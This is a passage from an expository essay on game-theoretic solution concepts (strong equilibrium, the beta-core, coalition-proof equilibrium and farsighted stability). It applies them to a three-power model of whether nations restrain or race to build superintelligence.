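This condition reveals a weakness in the three-power example that strong equilibrium does not reveal. When v = 2.5, all-restrain withstands every coalition, but suppose that C nevertheless builds for reasons of its own. A and B then get 2 each instead of 3, so all-restrain is not even 1-immune. If A knows that C is building, A gets 2.5 by building too and only 2 by helping B to stop C. Once A builds, B gets 0 by restraining and 1 by building, so all three powers end up building.

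To keep A from joining C, v would have to be no more than w, the payoff from helping to stop a lone builder (2 here). Raising w would also work, for instance by sharing the burden of enforcement or compensating the powers that carry it out. The gap between v and w therefore matters as well as the gap between v and 3.

Complete robustness is often impossible to achieve. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern describe a network in which players pay to send messages. If one player never replies, another could save money by not writing to it. Any useful protocol therefore gives somebody a reason to deviate once the silent player's identity is known. The three suggest that designers may do better to guard against the particular kinds of odd behaviour they expect.

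### How hard strong equilibria are to find

Every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Even deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists can be very difficult. Liu and colleagues review the main results. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2008 that the decision is NP-complete for symmetric games with two players, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2022 Berthelsen and Hansen showed that with three players the decision is as hard as determining whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

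Limiting the size of coalitions does not necessarily make the problem easier. In the networks that Rahn and Schäfer studied, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists remains NP-complete even when only coalitions of a fixed size count, although an efficient method exists if the network is a tree. Liu and colleagues find a similar pattern for their substitute, where the time needed grows exponentially with how densely the players' interests are connected rather than with the number of players. In an AI race almost everyone's actions affect everyone else, so this helps little.

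These results describe how the work grows as games get larger, but a game about AI restraint need not be large. With ten powers and two options each, a computer can check all 1,023 deviations from all-restrain almost instantly. Estimating the payoffs is much harder, because nobody knows what v is for the United States and China, and no algorithm can determine it.

### Repeated games and the beta-core

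So far each power has chosen only once. If the powers face the same choice repeatedly, those outside a coalition can punish it later, so restraint may survive even when a coalition would gain by deviating in a single round. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, reasons that a group may give up a temporary advantage for fear of retaliation. A deviation threatens restraint only if the group can keep its higher payoffs after the others respond.

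Aumann calls a coalition beta-effective for a set of payoffs if, whatever the outsiders do, the coalition has a reply that gives each member at least their listed payoff. Both sides may randomise and coordinate their choices. The beta-core is the set of achievable payoffs that no coalition can improve on in this sense, so for each coalition the outsiders have some strategy that prevents its members from all getting more.

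The alpha-core is defined in the same way, except that the coalition must have a single strategy that works against everything the outsiders might do. This condition is harder to meet, so the alpha-core is at least as large as the beta-core.

Aumann's theorem concerns a game repeated infinitely by players who each care only about their long-run average payoff. The payoffs from strong equilibria of this repeated game are exactly the payoffs in the beta-core of the single game.

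According to *Dynamical systems associated to the β-core in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2017), the beta-core of the prisoner's dilemma consists of the payoffs that are Pareto efficient and give each player at least what that player could secure alone. Mutual cooperation qualifies in the version above, so the game has a strong equilibrium when repeated, though it has none when played once. But Aumann notes that some games have no payoffs of the required kind, so even their repeated versions have no strong equilibrium.

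In the three-power example with v = 4 and w = 2, universal restraint gives payoffs of (3, 3, 3). Checking each size of coalition shows that this payoff vector is in the beta-core.

- If A deviates alone, B and C keep restraining and strike any project A starts. A gets at most 3.
- If A and B deviate together, C builds. A and B then get 2 each by restraining, or 1 each by building. If only one of them builds, that power gets 4 and the other 0. Their total is never above 4, so they cannot both get more than 3.
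- If all three deviate, the largest total they can reach is 9, so they cannot all get more than 3.

The same argument covers every other single power and pair. By Aumann's theorem, restraint in every round is the result of some strong equilibrium of the repeated game, even though restraint fails the test when the game is played once. The third power cannot stop a pair from building, but it can build too and so make the project not worthwhile for the pair.

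Using long-run averages favors deterrence, because they give no weight to an advantage that lasts only a few rounds. Suppose instead that each round counts δ times as much as the one before. A and B get 4 in the round when they defect and at most 2 on average in later rounds, so the threat deters them if 4(1 − δ) + 2δ is no more than 3, which means δ must be at least 1/2.

That may be too much to ask. δ also reflects the chance of another round, which superintelligence might allow A and B to prevent. C's payoff of 0 represents being at their mercy, a poor position from which to start a rival project. The theorem better fits smaller, more gradual breaches, such as exceeding an annual limit on computing power, because C could still respond the following year.

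### Whether the threat to build is credible

While A and B are building, C gains by carrying out its threat, since building raises its payoff from 0 to 1. The threat is less credible once they stop. Suppose A and B build for one round, gain 1 each and go back to restraint. To leave them worse off overall, C has to build for two more rounds while A and B strike its projects. In each of those rounds A and B get 2 instead of 3, while C gets 0 instead of 3. Over the two rounds, A and B lose 2 each and C loses 6. C might well prefer to forgo the punishment, and A and B may count on that.

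Rubinstein (1980), in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, studies the stricter condition that no coalition gains by deviating at any point, including after somebody has broken the rules. He proves that this condition leaves the set of possible payoffs unchanged if players care only about long-run averages. C's loss of 6 averages to zero over an infinite future, so punishing does not lower C's long-run payoff.

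But he also gives an example in which credibility matters, using the overtaking criterion. Under this criterion, one stream of payoffs is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, so a loss of 6 counts however long the game lasts. Real governments would surely mind such a loss. Aumann's theorem therefore shows that C has a threat strong enough to deter A and B, but not that C would carry it out if C cared about every round.

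Punishing any breach by having all three powers build forever would not solve the problem. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk would carry out a punishment that hurts them all. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, similarly show that a plan in which all players always act alike withstands coalitions only if its outcome would withstand them in a single round, and all-restrain would not at v = 4.

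Ali and Liu find that punishing one member of a coalition works better. A coalition needs every member's consent, so the players can agree in advance which member of each possible pair to punish, much as Kleiman's enforcer announces that Al will be the one punished. If the players are patient enough and no two have exactly the same interests, deterring coalitions is no harder than deterring individuals. Secret side payments weaken the scheme because B could compensate A for being punished. But by building, C can still hold A and B to a combined payoff of 4, compared with the 6 they get from restraint. Ali and Liu's results therefore imply that sufficiently patient powers could sustain restraint even if pairs could pay each other in secret.

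There are few ways to punish A alone in the three-power example. One is for B and C to build together, which leaves A with at most 1 and gives B and C an obvious incentive to carry out the threat. Restraint would then depend on a promise to answer one pair's superintelligence project with another's. A fine or trade ban aimed at A would be much safer, provided A lost more from it than the 1 it gained by building with B.

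## Coalition-proof equilibrium and the demand that defection be credible

An arrangement fails the test of strong equilibrium if any group could gain from a joint plan to defect, even a plan that its members would never carry out. Suppose A and B agree to build together, but B would do even better by restraining at the last moment and leaving A to face the strikes alone. No court can enforce the agreement, so A would be foolish to rely on it. Bernheim and colleagues designed a weaker test for such situations. Restraint only has to withstand plans that the defectors themselves would keep to, because powers that cannot enforce an agreement to restrain cannot enforce an agreement to defect either.

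The view assumes that would-be defectors can talk to each other. Peleg (1992) points out in *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* that when a game has several equilibria, the players have to meet and coordinate to choose one. The three-power example has two stable outcomes in pure strategies, all-restrain and all-build, so the powers would want to meet, and if all three can meet, two of them can presumably meet without the third.

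*Cooperation and Competition when Bidding for Complex Projects* (2014) illustrates coalition-proof equilibrium with players who start in one room, where they discuss their strategies. They then leave one by one. A player who has left can no longer change strategy, but those still in the room can talk and change theirs together. An agreement therefore has to suit every group that might remain.

### Building the definition up from one player

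The definition is recursive, so for a game of any size it relies on the definition for smaller games. Ali and Liu restate it in steps.

- **One player.** A strategy is coalition-proof if it gives the player the highest payoff available.
- **Two players.** A pair of strategies is self-enforcing if each is a best reply to the other. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing pair gives both players more.
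- **Three players.** If C keeps to its strategy, A and B face a two-player game of their own. A set of three strategies is self-enforcing if each pair's part of it is coalition-proof in that smaller game, and each single player's part is a best reply. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing set gives all three more.
- **More players.** The same two conditions apply, with every smaller group taking the place of the pairs and single players.

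Let N be the set of all players and s their strategies. We call s self-enforcing if, for every group C smaller than N, the strategies of C's members are coalition-proof in the game they face when everyone else keeps to s. We call s coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing s′ gives every player i a higher payoff, uᵢ(s′) > uᵢ(s).

In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) reach the same concept by classifying deviations as self-enforcing or not. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group of the deviators has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group, from one player up to everyone, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

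Under either wording, a betrayal counts only if it is credible. Suppose A, B and C plan to defect from a larger arrangement, and A and B could gain by double-crossing C. This undermines the plan only if neither A nor B would then double-cross the other. If one of them would, their betrayal of C is not credible, so distrust between A and B may allow the three to go ahead with the plan.

This nesting makes coalition-proofness more work to check than strong equilibrium. Ten powers can form 1,023 coalitions, counting single powers, but there are 57,002 ways to pair a coalition with a smaller group inside it. Coalition-proofness is also easier to satisfy, since every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

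### Two players

With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium is better for both. A strategy profile that is not a Nash equilibrium fails because at least one player would gain by deviating alone. A joint deviation counts only if neither player would then gain by abandoning it alone, so it must lead to another Nash equilibrium.

The rule gives sensible answers in the two-player games described so far. The friends who prefer different coffee shops have two coalition-proof equilibria, because moving from one shop to the other always makes one of them worse off. In Trust, mutual pause and mutual race are both stable, but only mutual pause is coalition-proof, since two racing states could agree to stop and neither would then want to restart.

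In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof because neither player would keep an agreement to cooperate. Strong equilibrium makes no prediction in this game, but coalition-proof equilibrium predicts a race. That prediction is probably right if the game is played only once and the actual payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

### A pair that would keep its word

In the three-power example, v is 4 and w is 2. To test all-restrain, we suppose that C restrains and look at the remaining game between A and B. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

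| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| A builds | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, and both powers prefer the one in which they build. Once they have agreed to build, a power that backs out gets 2 instead of 4. That makes the agreement self-enforcing, so all-restrain is not coalition-proof.

All-build passes. Suppose that C builds, and consider whether A and B would restrain together in order to stop it.

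| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B would both gain by restraining, but each would do better by abandoning the other and building alongside C. All three powers would also gain if they all restrained, but any two of them would break that treaty by building, and neither of the two would have a reason to desert the other.

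The randomised equilibrium is not coalition-proof either. If C builds 39 per cent of the time, A and B can raise their payoffs from about 2.06 to 2.82 by both building for certain, and a partner who backed out would get only about 1.22. All-build is therefore the only coalition-proof equilibrium. Free discussion would not get the three powers out of the race, even though each would prefer to be out of it.

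### A pair that would not

If w rises to 4.4, a power that restrains does very well when a lone builder fails. If C restrains, A and B face the following game.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 4.4, 0 |
| A builds | 0, 4.4 | 4, 4 |

A and B each do better by restraining, whatever the other does. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which going through with the joint defection is the cooperative choice. Each would promise to build and then restrain, leaving the other to be struck, so all-restrain is coalition-proof. It is still not a strong equilibrium, because A and B would each get 4 instead of 3 if both built.

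Changing w also reverses the result for all-build. The three powers can now agree to stop racing, since no pair could credibly break the agreement. The value of w therefore determines whether the powers end up with 3 each or 1 each. No power receives w in either outcome, and it matters only because it tempts a partner to back out.

| v | w | Is all-restrain a Nash equilibrium? | Is it coalition-proof? | Is it strong? | Coalition-proof outcome |
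|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Yes | No | No | All build |
| 4 | 4.4 | Yes | Yes | No | All restrain |
| 2.5 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All restrain |

### The condition that w exceed v

If v is 3 or less, all-restrain is a strong equilibrium and therefore coalition-proof, whatever w is. If v is more than 3, the result depends on whether a partner would back out at the last moment. A partner gets v by keeping to the plan and w by backing out while the other builds, so in this case all-restrain is coalition-proof exactly when w is greater than v.

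If v and w are both 4, the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Two powers can leave all-restrain by building together, or leave all-build by restraining together to stop the third, and in either case neither gains by backing out. The randomised equilibrium fails in the same way. Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but this one shows how a small change in payoffs can move the powers from one outcome to the other.

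The condition is hard to meet. It matters only when v is above 3, so w must be above 3 too. Powers must therefore gain more from catching a violator than from having no violations, and normally they gain less. With the original w of 2, meeting the condition at v = 4 would take a bonus of more than 2 for each enforcer. The bonus might come from the violator's confiscated chips or from a fund that all members had paid into. It would be cheaper to reward only the partner who backs out, much as competition authorities offer leniency to informers.

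Large bonuses would give the three powers a reason to stage a violation. If w were above 4.5, two enforcers would together receive more than 9, which is more than all three powers get from restraint, so all three could gain by dividing the proceeds. The power that volunteers to build would want its share in advance, but once it had that share it would prefer not to build, so this scheme is not self-enforcing either. Powers that deal with one another regularly might still manage it.

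The condition also becomes harder to meet as the prize grows. If two powers expected superintelligence to be worth 30 to each, backing out would have to be worth more than 30, and it is hard to see who could offer that. Coalition-proof equilibrium is therefore most useful to a planner when v is only a little above 3. For much larger prizes, it will usually lead to the same conclusion as strong equilibrium.

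### Moves in sequence

When A, B and C choose in turn and w is 2, each expects the next to join in, and all three build. At w = 4.4 this no longer happens. If exactly one power has built when C's turn comes, C gets 4.4 by restraining and 4 by building, so C restrains. If A has built, B therefore gets 4.4 by restraining but only 1 by building, because C would then build as well. A knows it would be the only builder, so it restrains, and B and C do the same.

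This still assumes that the strikes are automatic. Bernheim and colleagues also defined perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium, a version of their concept for games with several stages. It requires the players' strategies to be coalition-proof both at the start and in the rest of the game from each later stage, including stages reached only if someone breaches the agreement. This rules out threats that the enforcers would drop when the time came.

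In the three-power example, suppose that only A has built, and that B and C must both strike to stop it. If both strike, B and C each get 2. If A's project goes ahead, each gets some payoff x, or x − 1 if it struck alone.

When x is 1, there are two Nash equilibria at this stage, one in which both B and C strike and one in which neither does. Both prefer the first, and since they can talk, it is the only coalition-proof one. Communication helps deterrence here because B and C can agree to strike, so neither holds back for fear that the other will. When x is 2.5, perhaps because A seems friendly or because its retaliation would be terrible, each would rather let the project finish. A can foresee this and builds alone, so restraint fails even when there is only one defector.

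A might also offer B and C a share of its expected gains in return for not striking. They would have little reason to trust a promise to pay later, since nobody could make A keep its word once it had superintelligence, so A would have to pay before the strikes were due.

Punishments that hurt everyone are especially vulnerable to joint defection. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, discusses an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which two players meet twice. In each round, both get 5 if they cooperate fully, but either can cheat and get 6, leaving the other with 0. Two other outcomes are stable on their own, one worth 4 to each player and the other worth 2.

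The players might agree to cooperate fully in the first round and take the outcome worth 4 in the second, or the outcome worth 2 if anyone has cheated. A player who cheated would gain 1 and then lose 2, so the threat would deter cheating if the players were sure to carry it out, and each would get 9 in total. But after someone has cheated, both players prefer 4 to 2 and can agree to drop the punishment. Cheating would then go unpunished, so the best they can sustain is 4 in each round, or 8 in total. A threat to answer a breach of an AI agreement with a mutually ruinous trade war could fail for the same reason.

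*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the one-stage and multi-stage concepts to several economic problems, including how established firms deter new competitors and how players can cooperate in games with a fixed end.

For infinitely repeated games, Ali and Liu define a version in which each round's choices must be coalition-proof, given how they will affect later rounds. It is more lenient than their main concept, which counts joint deviations whether or not the partners would keep to them. Yet as players become very patient, the two versions come to sustain the same payoffs, because a group that can punish conspirators one at a time can deter them even if they trust one another. The credibility of a joint defection therefore matters most when later rounds matter little, as they would if the first successful project ended the contest.

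### Games with no coalition-proof equilibrium

Critics of the concept most often complain that some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. *Cooperation and Competition when Bidding for Complex Projects* gives a simple example. A project has a budget of 5, and any two of three identical agents can carry it out. Each agent will work only for a salary above 2, so the two winners each earn less than 3, and the third agent earns nothing. The agent left out can offer the lower-paid winner slightly more to switch partners and still be better off, and whoever loses their place can do the same.

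A similar game poses the same problem even if the players can use a shared lottery to decide who teams up with whom. Moreno and Wooders take this example from Einy and Peleg. In effect, any two of the three players can shut out the third and divide 5 between them, with 3 going to the senior partner and 2 to the junior. Player 1 is senior to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1.

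Under any lottery that no single player would disobey, the worst-off player expects at most 5/3 and their senior partner at most 13/5. The worst-off player can always propose that the two of them team up for certain, which would raise their payoffs to 2 and 3 respectively. This plan is self-enforcing because the senior partner gets the most that the game offers, and the junior partner could get no more than 5/3 by backing out. So no lottery is coalition-proof. Liu and colleagues prove that coalition-proof equilibria can fail to exist with three players even under a broader notion of coordinated play.

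Three AI powers could be in this position if any two could dominate the third and the spoils were easy to divide. In the three-power example, the excluded power, C, can spoil the prize by building too, so all-build is stable at w = 2. If C were too weak to do that, the contest might look more like the one for the five coins, in which no coalition lasts long.

### Conditions that guarantee one

Two-player games always have a coalition-proof equilibrium, so any model with only the United States and China has at least one. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) finds a similar cutoff in games where an informed player chooses what to reveal and the coalitions are made up of that player's possible types. A coalition-proof equilibrium always exists with two types but may not exist with three.

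Moreno and Wooders prove a result for larger games that relies on repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, does better whatever the other players do. Deleting these strategies may leave others dominated, so the process continues until no dominated strategies are left. If one of the remaining outcomes is at least as good for every player as all the others, it is coalition-proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection remains, so it is coalition-proof.

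In the three-power example at v = 4 and w = 2, the process deletes nothing, because restraining is the best reply when the other two restrain and building is the best reply when the other two build. No outcome is best for everyone, since A and B like building together most and C likes it least, so the theorem does not apply. It does apply when v and w are both at most 3, but all-restrain is then already a strong equilibrium.

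Moreno and Wooders also describe results that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts obtained in 1994 for games with strategic complementarities. In these games, each player has more reason to do something the more the others do it. If such a game has only one Nash equilibrium, it is coalition-proof. If there are several, and every player is worse off when the others do more, the equilibrium with the least activity is coalition-proof. An ordinary arms race may be such a game, since each state wants more weapons when its rivals add weapons and is less secure when they do. The lowest equilibrium level of armament would then be coalition-proof.

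This result does not apply to the three-power AI example, because a second builder helps the first, which violates the condition. It is more likely to hold for gradual competition, such as buying chips, where a rival's purchases never help anyone else.

Repetition can also stabilize games with a circular structure like that of the five coins. In an example from Ali and Liu, Ann, Bella and Carol have to decide which two of them will share a room. Each gets 3 from her favourite roommate, 2 from the other and 1 from living alone. Ann prefers Bella, Bella prefers Carol, and Carol prefers Ann. If they choose only once, no pair is stable, because Bella would leave Ann for Carol, Carol would leave Bella for Ann, and Ann would leave Carol for Bella.

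If they choose every month, Ann and Bella can stay together if Ann threatens to share with Carol from the month after Bella leaves. Bella would then get 3 for one month and 1 from then on, instead of a steady 2. The threat deters her if δ, the weight she puts on each month relative to the one before, is at least 1/2. Three AI powers could use such a threat only if the power excluded by the first defection could still find a new partner.

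### New pacts with outsiders

A second objection is that the definition allows only the deviators to reconsider. If A and B agree to build, the test covers A or B backing out, but not B making a new agreement with C. The game theorist Ehud Kalai raised this problem, and Chakravorti and Kahn (1991) tried to solve it in *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*.

The omission can make a large difference. If v = 4 and w = 2.5, the pair's plan is self-enforcing, because a partner who backs out loses 1.5. But if B backs out, C's payoff rises from 0 to 2.5, so C could pay B 2 to switch sides. That would leave B with 4.5 and C with 0.5, both better off than under the pair's plan. In general, C can afford to pay B enough to switch whenever 2w > v, a much weaker requirement than w > v. A could outbid C, since A would lose 4 if B left, but only if A learned of the offer in time.

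The pact also depends on C believing what B tells it. Joint deviations are usually secret, so C may have only B's word that A is building. Chakravorti and Kahn suggest that Bernheim and colleagues excluded outsiders because of this information problem.

Their own solution is that an outsider should believe a deviator who would have no reason to lie. C can trust B's warning if C would gain from their pact whenever B would. If B would also gain from tricking C into striking an innocent A, which is easy to imagine among three rivals, C should not rely on the warning.

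Allowing these pacts creates more ways to break both an arrangement and the plans against it. As a result, some equilibria pass the original test but fail Chakravorti and Kahn's, and others do the reverse. Xue would also let outsiders reply on their own. Everyone would look ahead to where the replies will end, which is the idea behind farsighted stability.

### When players can coordinate their randomness

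The original concept assumes that players who randomise do so independently. Players who can talk may do better by basing their choices on a shared lottery, and Moreno and Wooders show that this can change which agreements survive.

Their main example is a coin game that can be told as a story about two burglars and a guard. The guard can watch only one of two doors. If both burglars go to the unwatched door, each gains 1 and the guard loses 2. Otherwise each burglar loses 1 and the guard gains 2.

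The game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In the two pure equilibria, both burglars go to the door that the guard is watching. Neither gains by switching doors alone, but both gain by switching together. In the third equilibrium, all three players choose at random. The burglars succeed a quarter of the time, because they often turn up at different doors, and each has an expected payoff of −1/2. By agreeing on a door, they can raise this to 0.

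A shared coin solves the problem. The burglars toss it to decide which door they will both try, while the guard tosses another coin in private. Everyone's expected payoff is now 0, and no player or group can improve on that. This is the only coalition-proof equilibrium when players can correlate their choices.

Allowing correlation can also disqualify an agreement that was coalition-proof without it. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market that can support only one. Each loses 2 if both enter, and each gets 0 if neither does. If only one enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. When each enters with probability 1/2, each expects to lose 1/2, and this equilibrium is coalition-proof under the original definition. But if each firm first announces what it intends to do, and both follow the announcements when they are compatible, they can cut each firm's expected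 loss to 5/16.

When groups plan their deviations also matters. Moreno and Wooders assume that they plan before each player receives instructions from the lottery, as do Milgrom and Roberts (1996) in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, while Einy and Peleg (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria*, assume that they plan afterwards.

A game of Chicken illustrates the difference. Two players each choose whether to yield or stand firm. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both stand firm. If only one stands firm, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. A lottery that gives equal chances to every outcome except mutual firmness is worth 5 to each player. Before the draw, both would prefer a lottery that selects mutual yielding half the time, which is worth 5.25 to each. After the draw, a player told to stand firm expects 7, the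 best payoff in the game, and will not agree to a change. The first lottery therefore passes Einy and Peleg's test but fails Moreno and Wooders's.

In *Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium*, Ray (1996) treats the lottery as part of the equilibrium, so players can coordinate only through it. This may better describe governments that communicate through a few official channels.

In the three-power example at v = 4 and w = 4.4, restraint survives even if the powers can coordinate through shared lotteries. While C restrains, A and B each do better by restraining, whatever the other does, so no lottery could keep them both to a plan to build. No lottery could make all three better off than restraint does, because their payoffs never total more than the 9 they get from restraint.

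## Farsighted stability and the replies of outsiders

Strong equilibrium and coalition-proof equilibrium both assume that everyone outside a coalition keeps the same strategy. That is why all-restrain fails both tests in the three-power example when v is 4 and w is 2. But once A and B build, C does better by building too, which leaves A and B with 1 each. If A and B are farsighted, meaning that they look ahead to such replies, they have no reason to give up the 3 they each get from restraint.

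In *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, Xue (1996) argues that coalition-proof equilibrium is shortsighted and illustrates this with a three-player game. The players start with payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 can jointly change strategy and get 3 each, which leaves player 3 with 0. Neither partner would then back out, so the starting point is not coalition-proof. But player 3 would respond by changing strategy too, making the payoffs 1, 4 and 1. Player 1 would end up worse off than at the start, so a farsighted player 1 would refuse to take part.

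Foresight can also encourage deviations. In another of Xue's games, players 1 and 2 get 2 each in a strong equilibrium. They can jointly deviate in a way that leaves their own payoffs at 2 and cuts player 3's to 0. Player 3's best response then gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 and 4, so they would deviate to provoke it. Two AI powers might similarly start a project that neither wanted in order to force the third into a worse bargain, and a test for strong equilibrium would not reveal the danger.

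### Stable sets and chains of moves

The formal theory starts from the stable set, an idea John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. One outcome dominates another if some coalition can bring about the first and all the coalition's members prefer it to the second. A set of outcomes is stable if no outcome in the set dominates another in the set, and every outcome outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

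Greenberg (1989), in *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system*, showed that both earlier tests fit this format. In a suitably defined system, the strong equilibria are the outcomes that nothing dominates, and the coalition-proof equilibria come from the system's only stable set. The coalition-proof test therefore rejects a dominated outcome only if an outcome that dominates it is itself stable.

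Dominance takes only one move into account. As Ray and Vohra recount in *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2015), John Harsanyi criticised stable sets for this in 1974. A coalition might gain by moving from a stable outcome to an unstable one, which others would then replace. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered such a move harmless because the gain would be temporary. Harsanyi pointed out that the coalition might also prefer the final outcome to the original one, and might make the first move to reach it.

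Chwe (1994), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, developed the idea for players who act publicly, cannot make binding contracts and expect reactions to reactions without limit. The central concept is indirect dominance, which is defined on a chain of outcomes x₀, x₁, …, xₘ. Coalition Sₖ moves from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ by changing its members' strategies. The last outcome indirectly dominates the first if every member i of every Sₖ prefers it to the outcome they are leaving, so that uᵢ(xₘ) > uᵢ(xₖ₋₁), regardless of the outcomes in between.

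Here is a chain in the three-power example that starts after A and B have built together.

| Move | Payoffs before it (A, B, C) | Each mover's payoff before it | Each mover's payoff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| C builds | 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All three stop building | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |

Everyone who moves gains by the end, so all-restrain indirectly dominates the outcome in which A and B build. A and B would have preferred that the chain never start, but C can move without their consent.

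### Restraint as a farsighted stable set

A farsighted stable set is a stable set defined by indirect rather than ordinary dominance. In the three-power example, the all-restrain outcome is one by itself, because a chain leads to it from every other outcome.

- If one power builds, it can stop and raise its payoff from 0 to 3.
- If two build, the third can build too, after which all three stop.
- If all three build, they can stop together and go from 1 to 3.

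The example also has three less reassuring farsighted stable sets, one for each pair. The set for A and B contains two outcomes: A and B build while C restrains, or C builds alone and the other two stop it. Suppose everyone expects one of these to be the final result. If C responds by building, A and B can stop their own projects and strike C's, which gives them 2 each instead of 1. C would end up with 0, the same as before, so it does not respond, and A and B keep their 4 each.

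These sets exist because C gets 0 both when two rivals shut it out and when they strike its project. If being shut out were worth −1 instead, C would prefer to build even if it expected to be struck, and all-restrain would be the only farsighted stable set. C's reply therefore deters its rivals only if C would rather be attacked than dominated, and not every state would. If China would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, as Wildeford and Delaney suggested, it could not be relied on to start a project that two stronger rivals were likely to destroy.

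Farsightedness also changes the prediction for the prisoner's dilemma. *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) shows that when players can move jointly, mutual cooperation is the only farsightedly stable outcome. If one player defects, the other defects in response, and then both return to cooperation. When players can move only one at a time, mutual defection is stable too, because a player who switches to cooperation alone does worse.

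Coalition-proof equilibrium predicts mutual defection in the same game. Farsighted stability gives a different result because it assumes that players can see each other's choices and reverse their own, and that only the final outcome affects their payoffs. These assumptions might hold for a while under an arms-control agreement with good inspections, but they don't hold for a choice made once and in secret.

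### The largest consistent set

A farsighted stable set assumes that deviators are optimistic and move if at least one chain would leave them better off. Chwe's solution, the largest consistent set, assumes that they are pessimistic and move only if every chain they consider possible would leave them better off.

The definition is circular in the same way as that of a stable set. A deviation is deterred if it might lead to a stable outcome that leaves at least one of the deviators no better off than before. That outcome can be the one the deviation reaches immediately or one that indirectly dominates the immediate outcome. A set of outcomes is consistent if it contains exactly those from which every deviation is deterred, and the largest consistent set contains all the others. Suzuki and Muto explain that the largest consistent set also contains every farsighted stable set.

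Pessimism makes many outcomes stable. Each of the three powers can build or restrain, so the example has eight outcomes, and the largest consistent set contains all eight. It even contains the outcome in which A builds alone, gets struck and receives 0. A could stop and get 3, but B and C might then build together and leave A with 0 again. That possibility is enough for the theory to allow A to keep building, though a real government would surely stop.

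The all-build outcome is stable for a more plausible reason, familiar from coalition-proof equilibrium. If all three agreed to stop, two of them might later defect and leave the third with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

If being shut out has a payoff of −1, the set of stable outcomes shrinks from eight to one. A power shut out by two rivals now gains by building, whatever follows, so no outcome with exactly two builders is stable. Nothing then deters a lone builder or three builders from stopping, so those outcomes are unstable too, and only all-restrain remains. A payoff of −0.01 would have the same effect, so a planner should be wary of relying on either the larger set or the smaller one.

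Extra options make the problem worse. Suzuki and Muto study a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. To approximate a game with many options, they let each player choose any probability of cooperating. The largest consistent set then contains every outcome worth at least 1 to both players, including full cooperation, full defection and many outcomes in between. Suzuki and Muto conclude that the set does not give a useful prediction here. Farsighted stable sets give more useful predictions when joint moves are possible, because each one essentially consists of a single outcome that neither player can improve on without hurting the other.

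Xue traces the problem to indirect dominance, which ignores what players might do along the way. In a small example, player 1 has a payoff of 6 and can stay put or move. If player 1 moves, player 2 can choose an outcome that gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 10, or the two can agree on an outcome with those payoffs reversed. Player 2 will take the 10, so player 1 should stay. But in the farsighted stable set, player 1 moves in the hope of an agreement that player 2 would never accept. The largest consistent set allows player 1 to stay, but still counts that agreement as a possible result.

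Xue's remedy is to test whole paths of moves and reject any that somebody would leave before the end. Ray and Vohra later addressed a related problem by requiring each coalition in a chain to make its best available move. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a key step in their proof and an extra condition that repairs the step.

### What a coalition can impose on outsiders

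In their 2015 paper, Ray and Vohra focused mainly on another flaw in Harsanyi's version of farsightedness, which is that it lets a breakaway coalition decide how the people it leaves behind will divide their payoffs. This power is hard to justify and has strange effects.

Ray and Vohra give an example with three players who can share 6 if they all work together. Any two can share 3 without the third, and a player alone gets nothing. Under Harsanyi's definition, a split of 1, 1 and 4 is stable but an equal split of 2 each is not. Yet the equal split looks very secure, since any two players already get 4 between them and could get only 3 by leaving.

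Ray and Vohra's own farsighted stable set requires a departing coalition to leave uninvolved groups alone. The equal split then forms a stable set by itself. Suppose the players are dividing the 6 as 4, 1 and 1. Player 2 walks out, leaving the other two with 3 to share. At least one of them now gets less than 2 and walks out as well. Everyone now has nothing, so all three agree to the equal split. Ray and Vohra prove more generally that in games like this, where larger groups always have something to gain by working together, any division that gives every smaller group more than it could get alone is a farsighted stable set by itself.

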